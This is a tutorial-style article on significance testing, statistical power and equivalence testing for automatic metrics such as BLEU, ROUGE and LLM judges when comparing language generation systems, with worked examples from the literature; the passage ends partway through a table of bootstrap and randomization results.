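# Statistical power and significance testing of automatic metrics for comparing natural language generation systems

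## What is being tested when two systems are compared by a metric

Natural language generation covers tasks in which a program writes text, such as translation, summarization and conversation. Most inputs have many acceptable outputs, so researchers cannot simply mark an output right or wrong. They can ask people to rate it, which takes time and money, or they can run an automatic metric, a program that scores the text, often by comparing it with a reference that a person wrote. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) found automatic metrics in about 95% of the 3,334 generation papers they reviewed from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. When a paper reports that a new system beats an old one, the evidence is usually a difference between two metric scores.

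Suppose two summarizers, A and B, each summarize the same 500 news articles. A scores 41.2 and B scores 40.6 on ROUGE, a metric that measures word overlap with a human-written summary. The articles are a sample meant to represent news articles in general. A may score eight points higher than B on a football report and eleven points lower on a court case, and A's 0.6-point lead is the average of 500 such differences, which mostly cancel out. With another 500 articles from the same newspapers, the gap might shrink, grow or change sign. Significance testing is the standard way to judge whether a gap of 0.6 is larger than chance in the choice of articles would readily produce.

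### What the metrics compute

BLEU comes from machine translation. For each length from one to four words, it counts how many of the output's n-grams (runs of consecutive words) also occur in the reference, and divides by the number of n-grams of that length in the output. A cap on the count stops a system from raising its score by repeating one matching word. BLEU then combines the four fractions into a single number and lowers it if the output is shorter than the reference.

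ROUGE is the counterpart of BLEU for summaries. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 count the single words and word pairs that the output shares with the reference, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both. Papers usually report the F1 score, which combines recall, the share of the reference found in the output, with precision, the share of the output found in the reference. As with BLEU, a correct paraphrase that shares few words with the reference scores low.

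BERTScore can match different words with similar meanings, such as "physician" and "doctor". It uses the language model BERT to turn each word of the output and the reference into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding sentence. It then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities.

QAEval uses questions instead of word matching. It generates questions from the reference summary, has a question-answering model answer them from the system's summary, and scores the summary by how many answers are correct. In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a survey of evaluation practice, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) describe the aim of such metrics as measuring whether two texts contain the same information.

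MetricX is a translation metric, a language model that Google trained on human quality ratings to predict the rating a person would give. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes the version that Google Translate entered in the 2025 evaluation task of WMT, the main annual machine translation competition.

GEMBA is a prompt, so it needs no training of its own. A researcher gives GPT-4 or a similar model the source sentence and the translation and asks for a quality score from 0 to 100. Metrics that use a large language model (LLM) this way are called "LLM-as-a-judge". According to Yang and colleagues, the share of generation papers using such a judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, slightly above the 43% that used human evaluation.

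BERTScore, QAEval, MetricX and GEMBA all produce one score for each segment, meaning one test input and the text that a system produced for it. The system-level score is then the plain average. The common ROUGE software works the same way: it computes a score for each summary and averages. BLEU does not. In its standard form it pools the whole test set before dividing anything. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, write the difference out for a simplified BLEU. If segment $i$ has $m_i$ matching n-grams out of $w_i$, then

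$$\text{pooled BLEU} = \frac{\sum_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad \text{averaged BLEU} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{m_i}{w_i}.$$

Suppose a short sentence has 5 matches out of 10 and a long one has 27 out of 30. Pooling the counts gives 32/40, or 0.80, while averaging the two sentence scores gives 0.70, because pooling weights each sentence by its length. Of the 345 papers that Cavalin and colleagues inspected, one averaged BLEU over segments. In their experiments, the correlation between pooled and averaged BLEU was only 0.48 across 492 system outputs. That figure deserves some caution, because they also report that pooled BLEU averages 0.29 on the original test sets and 0.43 on test sets redrawn at random from the originals, and redrawing should not move the average that far.

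When a system-level score is an average, the gap between A and B is an average of paired differences, one per input, and textbook methods for averages apply. This includes ROUGE averaged over 500 summaries. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2018) lists ROUGE beside BLEU among the measures that do not compute means, which is true of the F1 score for a single summary but not of the average. Pooled BLEU has no segment scores to average, and a single bad segment can change the total a lot. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) replaced the last sentence of one system's Japanese-to-English output with one token repeated 10,000 times, and BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7. If the score had been an average over a thousand segments, one segment could have moved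 it by at most 0.1.

### The terms of a test

Dror and colleagues define the difference between systems A and B as $\delta(X) = M(A,X) - M(B,X)$, the metric's score for A on test set $X$ minus its score for B. On the 500 articles this difference is 0.6, an observed value that needs no test. The test concerns the unknown true difference, the average over all articles of the kind that the 500 represent. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is zero or, in the one-sided version that Dror and colleagues use, that A is no better than B.

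The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis holds. To put a number on it, suppose that the paired differences between A and B scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 10 points. An average over 500 articles then has a standard error, its typical distance from the true value, of $10/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.45$ points. The observed 0.6 lies 1.34 standard errors from zero. Two equal systems would show a gap that far from zero, in one direction or the other, on about 18% of test sets, so p = 0.18. This is not the probability that A and B are equal, although readers often take it that way. (The paired t-test gets the scatter from the segment scores much as here, while the bootstrap and the permutation test get it by redrawing or relabelling the outputs.)

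Before looking at the result, the researcher fixes a significance level, usually 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis only if p falls below it. Here p is above it, so the 0.6 is not significant. A Type I error is declaring a difference where there is none, and a Type II error is missing a difference that is there. A sound test keeps the Type I error rate at or below the significance level. At a level of 0.05, about five of every 100 comparisons between equal systems will look significant.

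Power is the probability of avoiding a Type II error when the true difference has a given size. If A really is 0.6 points better, a test on 500 articles at the 0.05 level has a power of about 27%, so it would miss the difference roughly three times in four. With 2,000 articles, the power rises to about 77%. The nonsignificant result in the opening case is therefore very weak evidence that the two summarizers are equal.

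The effect size is how big the difference is, regardless of how sure anyone is of it. Here it is 0.6 ROUGE points, or 0.06 when divided by the standard deviation of 10. Significance depends on more than effect size. With 50,000 articles and the same scatter, an observed gap of 0.15 points would give a p-value below 0.001, though hardly anyone would notice the improvement. Conversely, when Marie and colleagues tested their sabotaged output, the drop of 6.8 BLEU points was not significant, because it all came from one sentence. Many of the papers that Dror and colleagues read used "significant" to mean only "large" or "important", which hides the distinction between size and significance.

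A confidence interval gives both pieces of information. The usual 95% interval is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here −0.28 to 1.48. If we drew many test sets and built an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. This interval contains zero, which matches the p-value above 0.05. The data are compatible with B being slightly better, and also with A being better by 1.4, which would be a large enough improvement to matter.

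### Three questions that papers merge

Everything so far concerns whether A outscores B on ROUGE for articles of this kind. This is a question about a program's output on a population of inputs, and it can be answered to any desired precision with enough articles.

System A can score higher on a metric even if people would not prefer its summaries. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) take as their target the true human difference, $\mathbb{E}[Y_1 - Y_2]$, where $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are the scores that people would give the two systems' outputs. The metric-only estimate is the average of the metric's paired differences over $M$ segments. Its variance shrinks in proportion to $1/M$, so it is very precise on a large test set. But it can still be wrong if the metric has a bias, meaning a disagreement with people that remains however many segments are scored.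 Gao and colleagues note that ordinary confidence intervals computed from metric scores alone offer no statistical guarantee about the human difference. For example, if ROUGE scores A higher but readers would rate B slightly higher, scoring a million articles with ROUGE makes the wrong answer look more certain.

In the Japanese-to-English news task at WMT 2020, for example, Marie and colleagues found that NiuTrans scored significantly higher than Tohoku-AIP-NTT in BLEU, 26.6 to 25.5. The two systems did not differ significantly on chrF, which matches characters instead of words, and Tohoku-AIP-NTT came first in the human evaluation. A paper that reported only BLEU would have found a significant difference but, judging by the human evaluation, favored the wrong system.

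The last question is whether BERTScore matches human judgments of systems better than ROUGE does. If people have ranked ten summarizers, there are 45 pairs to compare. Suppose ROUGE scores the system people prefer higher in 30 pairs, and BERTScore does so in 33 (these numbers are also invented). The three extra pairs might also be due to chance. Finding out requires more systems and more human ratings, because the comparison is now between two metrics, and A and B are only two of the ten data points.

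Writers conflate these questions when they support a claim such as "our model significantly improves summary quality" with a ROUGE table. Gehrmann and colleagues reviewed 66 generation papers from 2021 and judged 65 of them for this kind of overreach. Of those, 31 made claims about overall quality without evaluating it.

The phrase "the power of a metric" has the same ambiguity. Sometimes it means the power of a test that uses the metric to compare two systems, which is the probability of detecting, on 500 articles for example, that A truly outscores B. This power can be high even if the metric doesn't measure quality. A test based on word count would need only a handful of articles to distinguish a summarizer that writes 60 words from one that writes 50, since the difference hardly varies between articles. At other times the phrase means the probability that a study with a given number of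 systems and human ratings will detect that one metric agrees with people better than another. Running A and B on more articles raises the power of the comparison between A and B but does almost nothing for the comparison between ROUGE and BERTScore.

### How often papers test

Marie and colleagues annotated 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared at least two machine translation systems. The share that tested metric differences for significance peaked at 65.0% in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) reports that it was under 30% in the most recent of those years. Overall, 74.3% of the papers relied on BLEU alone, with no other metric and no human evaluation, and this share was 82.1% in 2019 and 2020.

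Across language processing as a whole, Dror and colleagues found significance tests in 63 of the 180 experimental long papers at the 2017 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and in 18 of 33 experimental papers in the association's journal that year. Of the 63 conference papers, 21 did not name the test, and 6 of the other 42 used one that did not suit their data. Significance testing was no more common for human evaluations. Among 48 papers from 2021 that included one, Gehrmann and colleagues found 12 that tested the results for significance and none that had calculated beforehand how many ratings they needed.

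Newer surveys measure related practices. Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, recorded which metrics 102 papers from 2023 used (BLEU 95 times, ROUGE 92, BERTScore 40) but not whether anyone tested the differences. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed language-model benchmarks and found that 16.0% used any statistical testing. The highest recent figure comes from *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), which estimates that 46 to 67% of papers from 2024 to 2026 that compare systems with an LLM judge report some kind of uncertainty. This estimate includes papers that give only a standard deviation. Fewer than one in four of these papers stated whether the evaluation was run more than once.

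## The paired t-test and its relatives

The 0.6-point gap over 500 articles, divided by its standard error of 0.45, was almost a paired t-test. The full test adds a correction for small samples, which is easiest to see with only ten articles. Suppose that subtracting B's ROUGE score from A's on each article gives these paired differences, in points:

4, −1, 3, 0, 5, 2, −2, 3, 1, 5.

They add up to 20, so the mean difference is 2.0. To measure the scatter, take each difference's distance from 2.0, square it and add up the squares, which gives 54. Dividing by 9 gives a variance of 6 and a standard deviation of √6 ≈ 2.45. (The divisor is 9 and not 10 because the ten distances always sum to zero, so the last one follows from the other nine.) The standard error of the mean is 2.45/√10 ≈ 0.775. The t statistic is the mean difference counted in standard errors:

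$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{2.0}{0.775} \approx 2.58$$

If the true mean difference is zero and the differences follow a normal distribution, t follows Student's t distribution with 9 degrees of freedom. Values at least 2.58 away from zero then occur about 3% of the time, so the two-sided p-value is 0.030. A researcher who had decided beforehand to test only whether A is better would halve it to 0.015. The normal distribution would give a two-sided p-value of 0.010, which is too small because a standard deviation estimated from ten differences can be far from the true value. With 500 articles, the two distributions would give almost the same p-value. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.25 to 3.75 points, so the difference is significant at the 5% level, but ten articles are too few to estimate its size precisely.

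### Why pairing helps

Some articles are harder to summarize than others, whichever system does it. Rankel, Conroy and colleagues (2011), in *Ranking Human and Machine Summarization Systems*, studied the Text Analysis Conference, a summarization competition that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran. In the 2010 data, scores differed between sets of source documents by far more than chance allows (p below 10⁻¹²). Subtracting B's score from A's on the same article removes the difficulty that the two share. In symbols,

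$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B),$$

and the covariance is large when both systems tend to score high on the same articles.

Suppose each system's scores on the ten articles have a variance of 30 and their covariance is 27, which gives a correlation of 0.9. The variance of the differences is then 30 + 30 − 54 = 6, as above. If A and B had summarized different articles, the covariance would be zero and the variance would be 60. The same 2-point gap would then have a standard error of 2.45, a t-statistic of 0.82 and a p-value of about 0.4.

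The competition's organizers had been comparing systems with an unpaired t-test, whose formula omits the covariance. Rankel and colleagues reran the comparisons with paired tests. They concentrated on pairs of one machine and one human summarizer, where they had good reason to think the differences were real, because the assessors' scores were significantly lower for every machine than for every human, whichever test was used. A test on ROUGE should therefore detect as many of these differences as possible. Of the 344 such pairs in 2010, the unpaired t-test on ROUGE-2 found significant differences in 275 and the paired t-test in 309. The gains in 2008 and 2009 were similar. Across all 1,275 pairs of the 51 summarizers in 2010, pairing raised the number of significant ROUGE-2 differences from 812 to 938, but this is weaker evidence because for most of these pairs nobody knows whether a difference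 exists.

Human ratings gain from pairing too, though by very different amounts. Gao and colleagues took six sets of human-rated translations from WMT and calculated how much the variance of the estimated gap grows if one ignores the pairing. The average increase over all pairs of systems was:

| Dataset | Extra variance without pairing |
|---|---|
| English to Russian, 2022 | 181% |
| English to German, 2022 | 128% |
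| Chinese to English, 2022 | 128% |
| Czech to Ukrainian, 2024 | 56% |
| Japanese to English, 2023 | 18% |
| English to Chinese, 2023 | 16% |

Variance is inversely proportional to the number of rated segments, so with a 181% increase, an unpaired study needs 2.8 times as many segments per system for the same precision. The large increases all come from 2022, when annotators marked individual errors, and the small ones from 2023, when they gave each segment an overall score. The languages and systems also changed, so the rating method may not be the reason.

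Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of language models from a public leaderboard, using scores that were either right or wrong. The paired test needed fewer examples than the unpaired test in every case, by a median factor of 2.15 (range 1.33 to 5.39). These results closely matched the theoretical factor of 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two systems' scores. The correlation of 0.9 in the ten-article example implies a factor of 10, so that example somewhat overstates the usual benefit of pairing.

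An unpaired design is the natural fallback when the two systems' scores come from different inputs, as can happen when raters have time for only part of the test set. Researchers who have scores for both systems on the same inputs have no reason to use it.

### What can go wrong with generated text

The paired t-test treats the inputs as independent draws. Test sets for translation usually consist of whole articles cut into sentences, and Zhu (2020) points out in *On the Statistical Significance Testing for Natural Language Processing* that sentences from one article depend on one another. If a system mistranslates a technical term, it probably does so in every sentence that contains it. A thousand sentences from eighty articles therefore hold less information than a thousand unrelated sentences. The usual standard error does not account for this, so both it and the p-value tend to be too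 small.

The differences need not be normal if the test set is large, because the average of many independent differences is close to normal. This approximation is poor when there are few inputs or the differences are very lopsided. Generation systems sometimes produce extreme outputs, for example when they repeat a phrase until they reach the length limit or answer in the wrong language. Suppose B fails like this on the last of the ten articles, so that the difference there is 50 points instead of 5. A's average lead grows from 2.0 to 6.5, but t falls to 1.33 and p rises to 0.22, because the one huge value increases the standard deviation proportionally more than the mean.

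The test also requires a system-level score that is an average of segment scores, which rules out BLEU in its standard, pooled form. In the earlier BLEU example, A matched 5 of 10 n-grams in the short sentence and 27 of 30 in the long one. Suppose B matches 7 of 10 and 24 of 30. A then has the higher pooled score, 32/40 to 31/40 (0.80 to 0.775), but B has the higher sentence average, 0.75 to 0.70. A t-test on sentence-level BLEU differences tests the averaged score, so it could find B significantly better even though A scores higher in a results table that reports pooled BLEU. Gao and colleagues note the same limit on their own methods, which all assume that a system's score is an average over inputs. Researchers can keep pooled BLEU by using the bootstrap or a permutation test, which recompute the whole score each time, or they can report sentence-averaged BLEU and test that.

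### Ranks, signs and yes/no scores

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test replaces the sizes of the differences with their ranks. It drops the zero from the ten differences and ranks the other nine by size, ignoring the sign and giving tied values their average rank. The two negative differences, −1 and −2, have ranks 1.5 and 3.5, which sum to 5, while the positive ones sum to 40. If each rank were equally likely to have a plus or minus sign, a split at least this uneven would occur in 20 of the 512 possible sign patterns, so p = 0.039. Changing the last difference from 5 to 50 doesn't change p, because that difference is the largest either way.

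The signed-rank test loses little power in exchange for this resistance to outliers. Rankel and colleagues cite the standard theory for large samples, in which it is 95% as efficient as the paired t-test when the differences are normal and never less than 86.4% as efficient for any symmetric distribution. At worst, then, it needs about 16% more inputs, and with heavy-tailed differences it can need far fewer. On their competition data the two tests performed almost alike. In 2010, the signed-rank test found 305 significant human–machine differences and the paired t-test found 309. They recommend the signed-rank test as the more powerful, but that holds only against the unpaired t-test, and nearly all of that gain came from pairing.

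The signed-rank test also has a different null hypothesis, that the differences are symmetric around zero. Suppose A beats B by 1 point on 90 articles out of 100 and loses by 9 points on the other 10. The mean difference is zero, so t is zero, but the signed-rank test still rejects its null hypothesis in A's favor, with a p-value far below 0.001. A system that usually writes slightly better summaries but occasionally fails badly could produce data like these. Whether that system is better depends on how much the failures matter, which the test does not measure. If a paper's claim is about the average score, the signed-rank test is a safe substitute for the t-test only when the differences are roughly symmetric.

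The sign test uses still less information, only how often each system wins. In the ten-article example, A wins seven times, B wins twice, and one article is a tie. If both systems were equally likely to win each untied article, a split at least this uneven in either direction would have a probability of 0.18, so the sign test misses the difference that the other two tests detect. It suits data in which the sizes of the differences are meaningless or unavailable, for example when annotators or an LLM judge only pick the better of two texts.

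McNemar's test applies when each output simply passes or fails. Suppose a judge decides whether each of 500 summaries is free of factual errors, and A passes on 400 articles and B on 380. The 420 articles on which both pass or both fail don't help to tell the systems apart. The information is in the other 80, where only A passes on 50 and only B on 30. McNemar's statistic is the squared difference between these counts divided by their sum:

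$$\frac{(50-30)^2}{50+30} = 5.0,$$

which gives p = 0.025. The exact version replaces this approximation with coin-flip probabilities, which makes it a sign test on the 80 articles. The choice can matter near the threshold. Kotawala reports a comparison of gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. The gap was 0.46 percentage points, with p = 0.049 by the approximation and 0.054 by the exact test. A paper could have called the result significant or not according to which version its software ran. It's better to report such a p-value as borderline than to argue about which side of 0.05 it falls on.

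### What the translation campaigns use

Gao and colleagues describe the paired t-test as the dominant parametric choice in research on translation and text generation, but WMT's organizers have mostly preferred tests that do not assume normal data. They used the sign test in 2012 and the bootstrap in 2016. Their designs were unpaired from 2020 to 2023, and in 2023 they used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, the unpaired counterpart of the signed-rank test. The 2024 and 2025 campaigns had paired designs, and the 2025 ranking used the signed-rank test. Gao and colleagues suggest that discrete ratings and small samples may explain the preference for nonparametric tests. For 2026, WMT (2026) planned contrastive human evaluation for nearly every submitted system, in which raters compare translations with one another and so produce paired ratings.

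All of these tests compare human ratings, not metric scores. In 2025 the organizers sorted the systems by average rating and gave each a range of ranks that extended up and down the list until it reached a system that differed significantly at the 0.05 level. For English to Ukrainian, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Algharb and Wenyiil all received the range 1 to 3, with average ratings of 90.3, 90.0 and 89.5 out of 100. The shared range means that the tests found no significant difference among the three systems, which does not show that they are equally good.

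### Showing that two systems are equal

A nonsignificant difference, like the 0.6-point gap on 500 articles, is weak evidence of a tie. A researcher who wants to claim that a cheaper summarizer is as good as an expensive one needs a test whose null hypothesis is that the cheaper one is worse by at least a chosen margin.

An equivalence test can support the claim that two systems, A and B, score nearly the same. The researcher first sets a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, say 1 ROUGE point. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least that large in either direction. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that A is worse than B by 1 point or more, and one of the hypothesis that A is better by 1 point or more. If both reject at the 0.05 level, the researcher can claim that the systems are equivalent within ±1 point. Checking whether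 the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within ±1 point gives the same result.

For the 500 articles, the 90% interval is −0.14 to 1.34. It contains zero and extends beyond 1, so the data show neither a difference nor equivalence within ±1 point, and the only remedy is to test more articles. In the earlier case of 50,000 articles and a 0.15-point gap, the interval is about 0.08 to 0.22, so those systems differ significantly but are equivalent within ±1 point.

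Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, tested whether a language model trained to reason more briefly had lost accuracy. On 8,983 problems, the new model scored 82.0% and the original 82.2%. The 95% interval for the difference was −0.77 to +0.36 points, and two one-sided tests established equivalence within ±1 point. On the 279 competition mathematics problems among them, the new model solved 3 more, which was also not a significant difference. The interval was 10 fewer to 16 more, or roughly −3.6 to +5.7 points, and the tests did not establish equivalence at any margin Lorup tried, up to ±3 points. Significance tests alone would have given "no significant difference" for both results. When Lorup let both models reason for longer, the new one solved 15 fewer of the 279, a significant difference.

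Lorup reports the smallest of three equivalence margins (±1, ±2 and ±3 points) that passes. This does not inflate the error rate, because any pair of systems that is equivalent within ±1 point is also equivalent within ±2 and ±3. The reader must still decide whether 3 points is a small difference. In one comparison, on 600 science questions with several attempts each, Lorup registered a margin of ±2 points in advance. The 90% interval ran from 20 fewer questions solved to 6 more. Twenty questions is 3.3 points, which is outside the margin, so Lorup reported that the result did not establish equivalence.

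## Bootstrap and permutation tests

The paired t-test estimates the scatter of a score difference with a formula that works only for averages, so it can't be used with pooled BLEU. A researcher could measure the scatter directly by translating 1,000 new test sets with both systems and recording the score difference on each, but researchers don't have that many. The bootstrap and the permutation test approximate this experiment using the outputs the researcher already has.

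### Redrawing the test set

Several papers on machine translation had used the bootstrap without laying out their method when Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, wrote it down step by step. To get a confidence interval for one system's BLEU score on 300 sentences:

1. Draw 300 sentences at random from the 300, with replacement. Some sentences come up twice or more, and about 37% of them do not come up at all.
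2. Compute BLEU on the drawn set.
3. Repeat both steps 1,000 times.
4. Sort the 1,000 scores and drop the lowest 25 and the highest 25. What remains spans the 95% interval.

The procedure assumes that resampling from the same 300 sentences makes the score vary about as much as drawing 300 new sentences would. Koehn tested this with 30,000 sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament. His Spanish-to-English system scored 28.9 on all of them, which he took as close enough to its true BLEU score. He then split the sentences into 100 test sets of 300, each spread across the whole collection, and computed a 95% interval from each set alone. The first interval ran from 26.5 to 30.7 and the second from 27.5 to 33.0. Of the 100 intervals, 97 contained 28.9, which is within chance variation of the expected 95.

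To compare two systems, Koehn redraws the sentences in the same way but scores both systems on each redrawn set and records which one scores higher. If one system scores higher on at least 95% of the sets, he concludes that it is better "with 95% statistical significance". This is a paired test because both systems are scored on the same sentences.

He checked this version on nine pairs of systems that translated different European languages into English, with test sets of 100 to 3,000 sentences. That made 4,140 comparisons. For each one he recorded how often the winner won and whether the same system also came out ahead on all 30,000 sentences:

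| Share of redrawn sets won | Winner really better | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59.9% | 52% | 261 |
| 60–69.9% | 72% | 253 |
| 70–79.9% | 77% | 324 |
| 80–89.9% | 88% | 520 |
| 90–94.9% | 95% | 363 |
| 95–97.9% | 98% | 394 |
| 98–98.9% | 99% | 245 |
| 99–99.9% | 100% | 738 |
| 100% | 100% | 1,042 |

The conclusions were right about as often as the win share suggested, or slightly more often, and Koehn describes the method as erring on the side of caution. But the experiment could not measure the Type I error rate, because all nine pairs really differed, by between 0.5 and 5.1 BLEU points. When someone tests many small changes to one system and most of them do nothing, the share of correct conclusions will probably be smaller at every level in the table.

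### Why the win share is not a p-value

In Koehn's paired procedure, A wins on about 91% of the sets redrawn from the 500 articles in the ROUGE example, and B wins on about 9%. A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the systems are equal, which would make the gaps scatter around zero, but the redrawn gaps scatter around the observed 0.6. The 9% should therefore not be reported as p = 0.09. Graham, Mathur and Baldwin (2014) point out in *Randomized Significance Tests in Machine Translation* that Koehn's procedure does not attempt to simulate the null hypothesis. Its result is a confidence interval in another form, since if A wins on 97.5% of the sets, the lower end of the 95% interval for the gap is zero.

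This also shows that Koehn's threshold is looser than it looks. When two systems are equal and the test set is large, A's win share is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. It exceeds 95% in about 5% of comparisons and falls below 5%, a 95% win for B, in about another 5%, so the rule declares a winner in about 10% of comparisons between equal systems. To keep the Type I error rate at 5%, a researcher who would accept either winner has to require a share of 97.5%. Equivalently, the researcher can double the smaller of the two shares and compare the result with 0.05. *Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026), a study of email assistants, computes a two-sided p-value this way from the shares of redrawn averages on either side of zero.

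Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein (2012), in *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP*, get a p-value by recentring. They assume that the gaps between two equal systems would have the same distribution as the redrawn gaps, only moved so that it centres on zero. If $\delta$ is the observed gap and $\delta^*_r$ the gap on redrawn set $r$, the moved gap is $\delta^*_r - \delta$. It is more extreme than the observed gap when $\delta^*_r - \delta > \delta$, so the one-sided p-value is the share of redrawn sets on which the gap exceeds twice the observed one:

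$$p \approx \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \mathbf{1}\left[\delta^*_r > 2\delta\right]$$

For the 500 articles, this means counting the sets on which A leads by more than 1.2 points, which make up about 9% of the total. B wins on the same share of sets because the redrawn gaps spread symmetrically around 0.6, which is halfway between 0 and 1.2. Doubling either share gives 0.18, as in the earlier calculation from the standard error.

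The two counts generally agree if the redrawn gaps average out to the observed gap and are symmetric around it. The first condition holds exactly for any score that is an average over segments, and approximately for pooled BLEU. The second holds for averages over large test sets but can fail on small ones, as it does for the ten ROUGE differences from the last section (4, −1, 3, 0, 5, 2, −2, 3, 1, 5). Across all ten billion ways to redraw the ten articles, B wins or ties in 0.44%, while A leads by more than 4 points, twice the observed 2.0, in only 0.12%. The first count is almost four times the second because the redrawn gaps have a slightly longer tail on B's side. The one-sided t-test gave 1.5%, so both counts are much too optimistic on ten articles.

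In a footnote, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues note several sources of error in the rule: the finite number of redraws, and the assumptions that the test set represents the population and that the redrawn gaps average out to the observed one. O'Connor (2018), in *Statistical Testing in NLP (II)*, a university lecture, lists the test with the remark "Subtle, debatable bug?". The slide does not elaborate, but the most doubtful assumption is that the null distribution has the same shape as the redrawn one. If the shapes differ, the test may reject the null hypothesis for that reason alone.

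O'Connor had objected more bluntly in a blog post, *p-values, CDF's, NLP etc* (2012), arguing that when a score is an average, the p-value follows from the size of the gap and its standard error, so the 2012 paper's plots of p-values against score gaps mostly reproduced the normal curve. Berg-Kirkpatrick answered in the comments that each pair of systems has a different standard error, so it was not obvious in advance that the points would fall along one curve. He also conceded that BLEU itself is close to normal on large test sets, apart from a kink where its length penalty sets in, so a formula-based test might work for BLEU too. With several thousand sentences, the choice among these methods therefore matters little. The recentring rule is still in use; *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025), for example, applies it with 1,000 redraws.

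Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues also used parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences, to check how often the winner on a test set is better overall. They treated the 24,000 English sentences of the Brown corpus as the whole population and drew test sets of 1,600 from it. In 92% of the 942 comparisons with a p-value between 0.04 and 0.06, the parser that won on the test set was also better on the full corpus. They then compared pairs of parsers on newspaper text and checked whether the winner also won on the Brown corpus. It did for 48% of the 58 pairs with a p-value near 0.05, which is no better than chance, and for 73% of the pairs with a p-value between 0.00125 and 0.0025. They conclude that predicting the Brown winner reasonably well from newspaper text requires a p-value below 0.00125. A bootstrap resamples only the text in the test set, so a p-value of 0.05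 is much weaker evidence about other kinds of text.

### Shuffling the labels

The permutation test starts from the null hypothesis and needs no recentring. *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics* (2022) states that hypothesis as independence between the system's label and the quality of its outputs. If it holds, then for any article the summary that came from A could just as well have come from B. Swapping the two labels at random therefore shows what gaps chance alone produces:

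1. Compute the gap between the two systems' real scores.
2. For each article, toss a coin. On heads, swap the two summaries, so that A gets B's and B gets A's.
3. Score the two mixed sets and record the gap.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $R$ times and count the gaps that are at least as large as the real one, in either direction. If there are $c$ of them, the two-sided p-value is $(c+1)/(R+1)$.

The added ones count the real labelling, which is itself one of the possible shufflings, and prevent a p-value of zero. With 500 articles there are $2^{500}$ ways to assign the labels, so researchers try a random sample of them, which is why many papers call the test approximate randomization.

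With ten articles, there are only 1,024 ways to swap the two systems' summaries, so the p-value can be computed exactly. ROUGE here is an average over articles, so swapping an article's two summaries flips the sign of its difference. The observed differences sum to 20 and their absolute values sum to 26, so a total of 20 or more requires the absolute values given a minus sign to sum to 3 or less. The nonzero absolute values are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5. There is one way to have no minus signs, two ways to make 1, three ways to make 2 (either 2, or both 1s) and six ways to make 3 (either 3, or a 1 with a 2). That makes 12 patterns, which doubles to 24 because the zero difference can take either sign. By symmetry, another 24 give a total of −20 or less. The two-sided p-value is therefore 48/1,024, or about 0.047.

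The t-test gave 0.030 for the same data. Most of the gap comes from the small number of totals that ten differences can produce. Half of the 48 assignments give a total of exactly 20 or −20, and the permutation test counts all of these ties in full. Counting them as half would give 0.035. A threshold of 22 would give a p-value of 0.023, and a threshold of 18 would give 0.078, so with these ten sizes the permutation test cannot produce a p-value between 0.023 and 0.047. The t-test can, because it assumes normally distributed differences and uses a continuous distribution. The steps between possible p-values become tiny as the test set grows, and on the 500 articles the two tests would give practically the same p-value.

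The t-test and the permutation test again give different results when one output is very bad. In the version of the example where B fails completely on the last article, making the difference there 50 instead of 5, the t-test's p-value rose to 0.22. The permutation p-value stays at 0.047 because the same 48 assignments still count as extreme. The permutation test also avoids the signed-rank test's weakness on lopsided data. In the earlier case of 90 narrow wins and 10 heavy losses, the mean difference is zero. Every shuffling produces a gap at least that large, so p = 1, even though A was clearly better by the signed-rank test.

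A permutation test can reject the null hypothesis even when two systems have the same average score, if their labels are not interchangeable in some other respect. This hardly affects the p-value for paired averages over many inputs. A more practical limitation is that, unlike the bootstrap, the test does not directly supply a confidence interval. Bestgen (2022), in *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval*, gives this as the main reason for preferring the bootstrap.

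### Does the bootstrap produce more false alarms?

For years, the standard reason to choose randomization over the bootstrap was a small experiment by Riezler and Maxwell (2005), in *On Some Pitfalls in Automatic Evaluation and Significance Testing for MT*. They built six variants of one translation system that differed only in which of several redundant features they used, so that all six should have been equally good. Then they compared the first variant with each of the others on 2,000 short sentences, using the NIST metric, a relative of BLEU that gives more weight to rare word sequences. The first three columns of figures are theirs, and the last doubles their bootstrap p-values:

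| Variants compared | NIST difference | Randomization p | Bootstrap p | Bootstrap p, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
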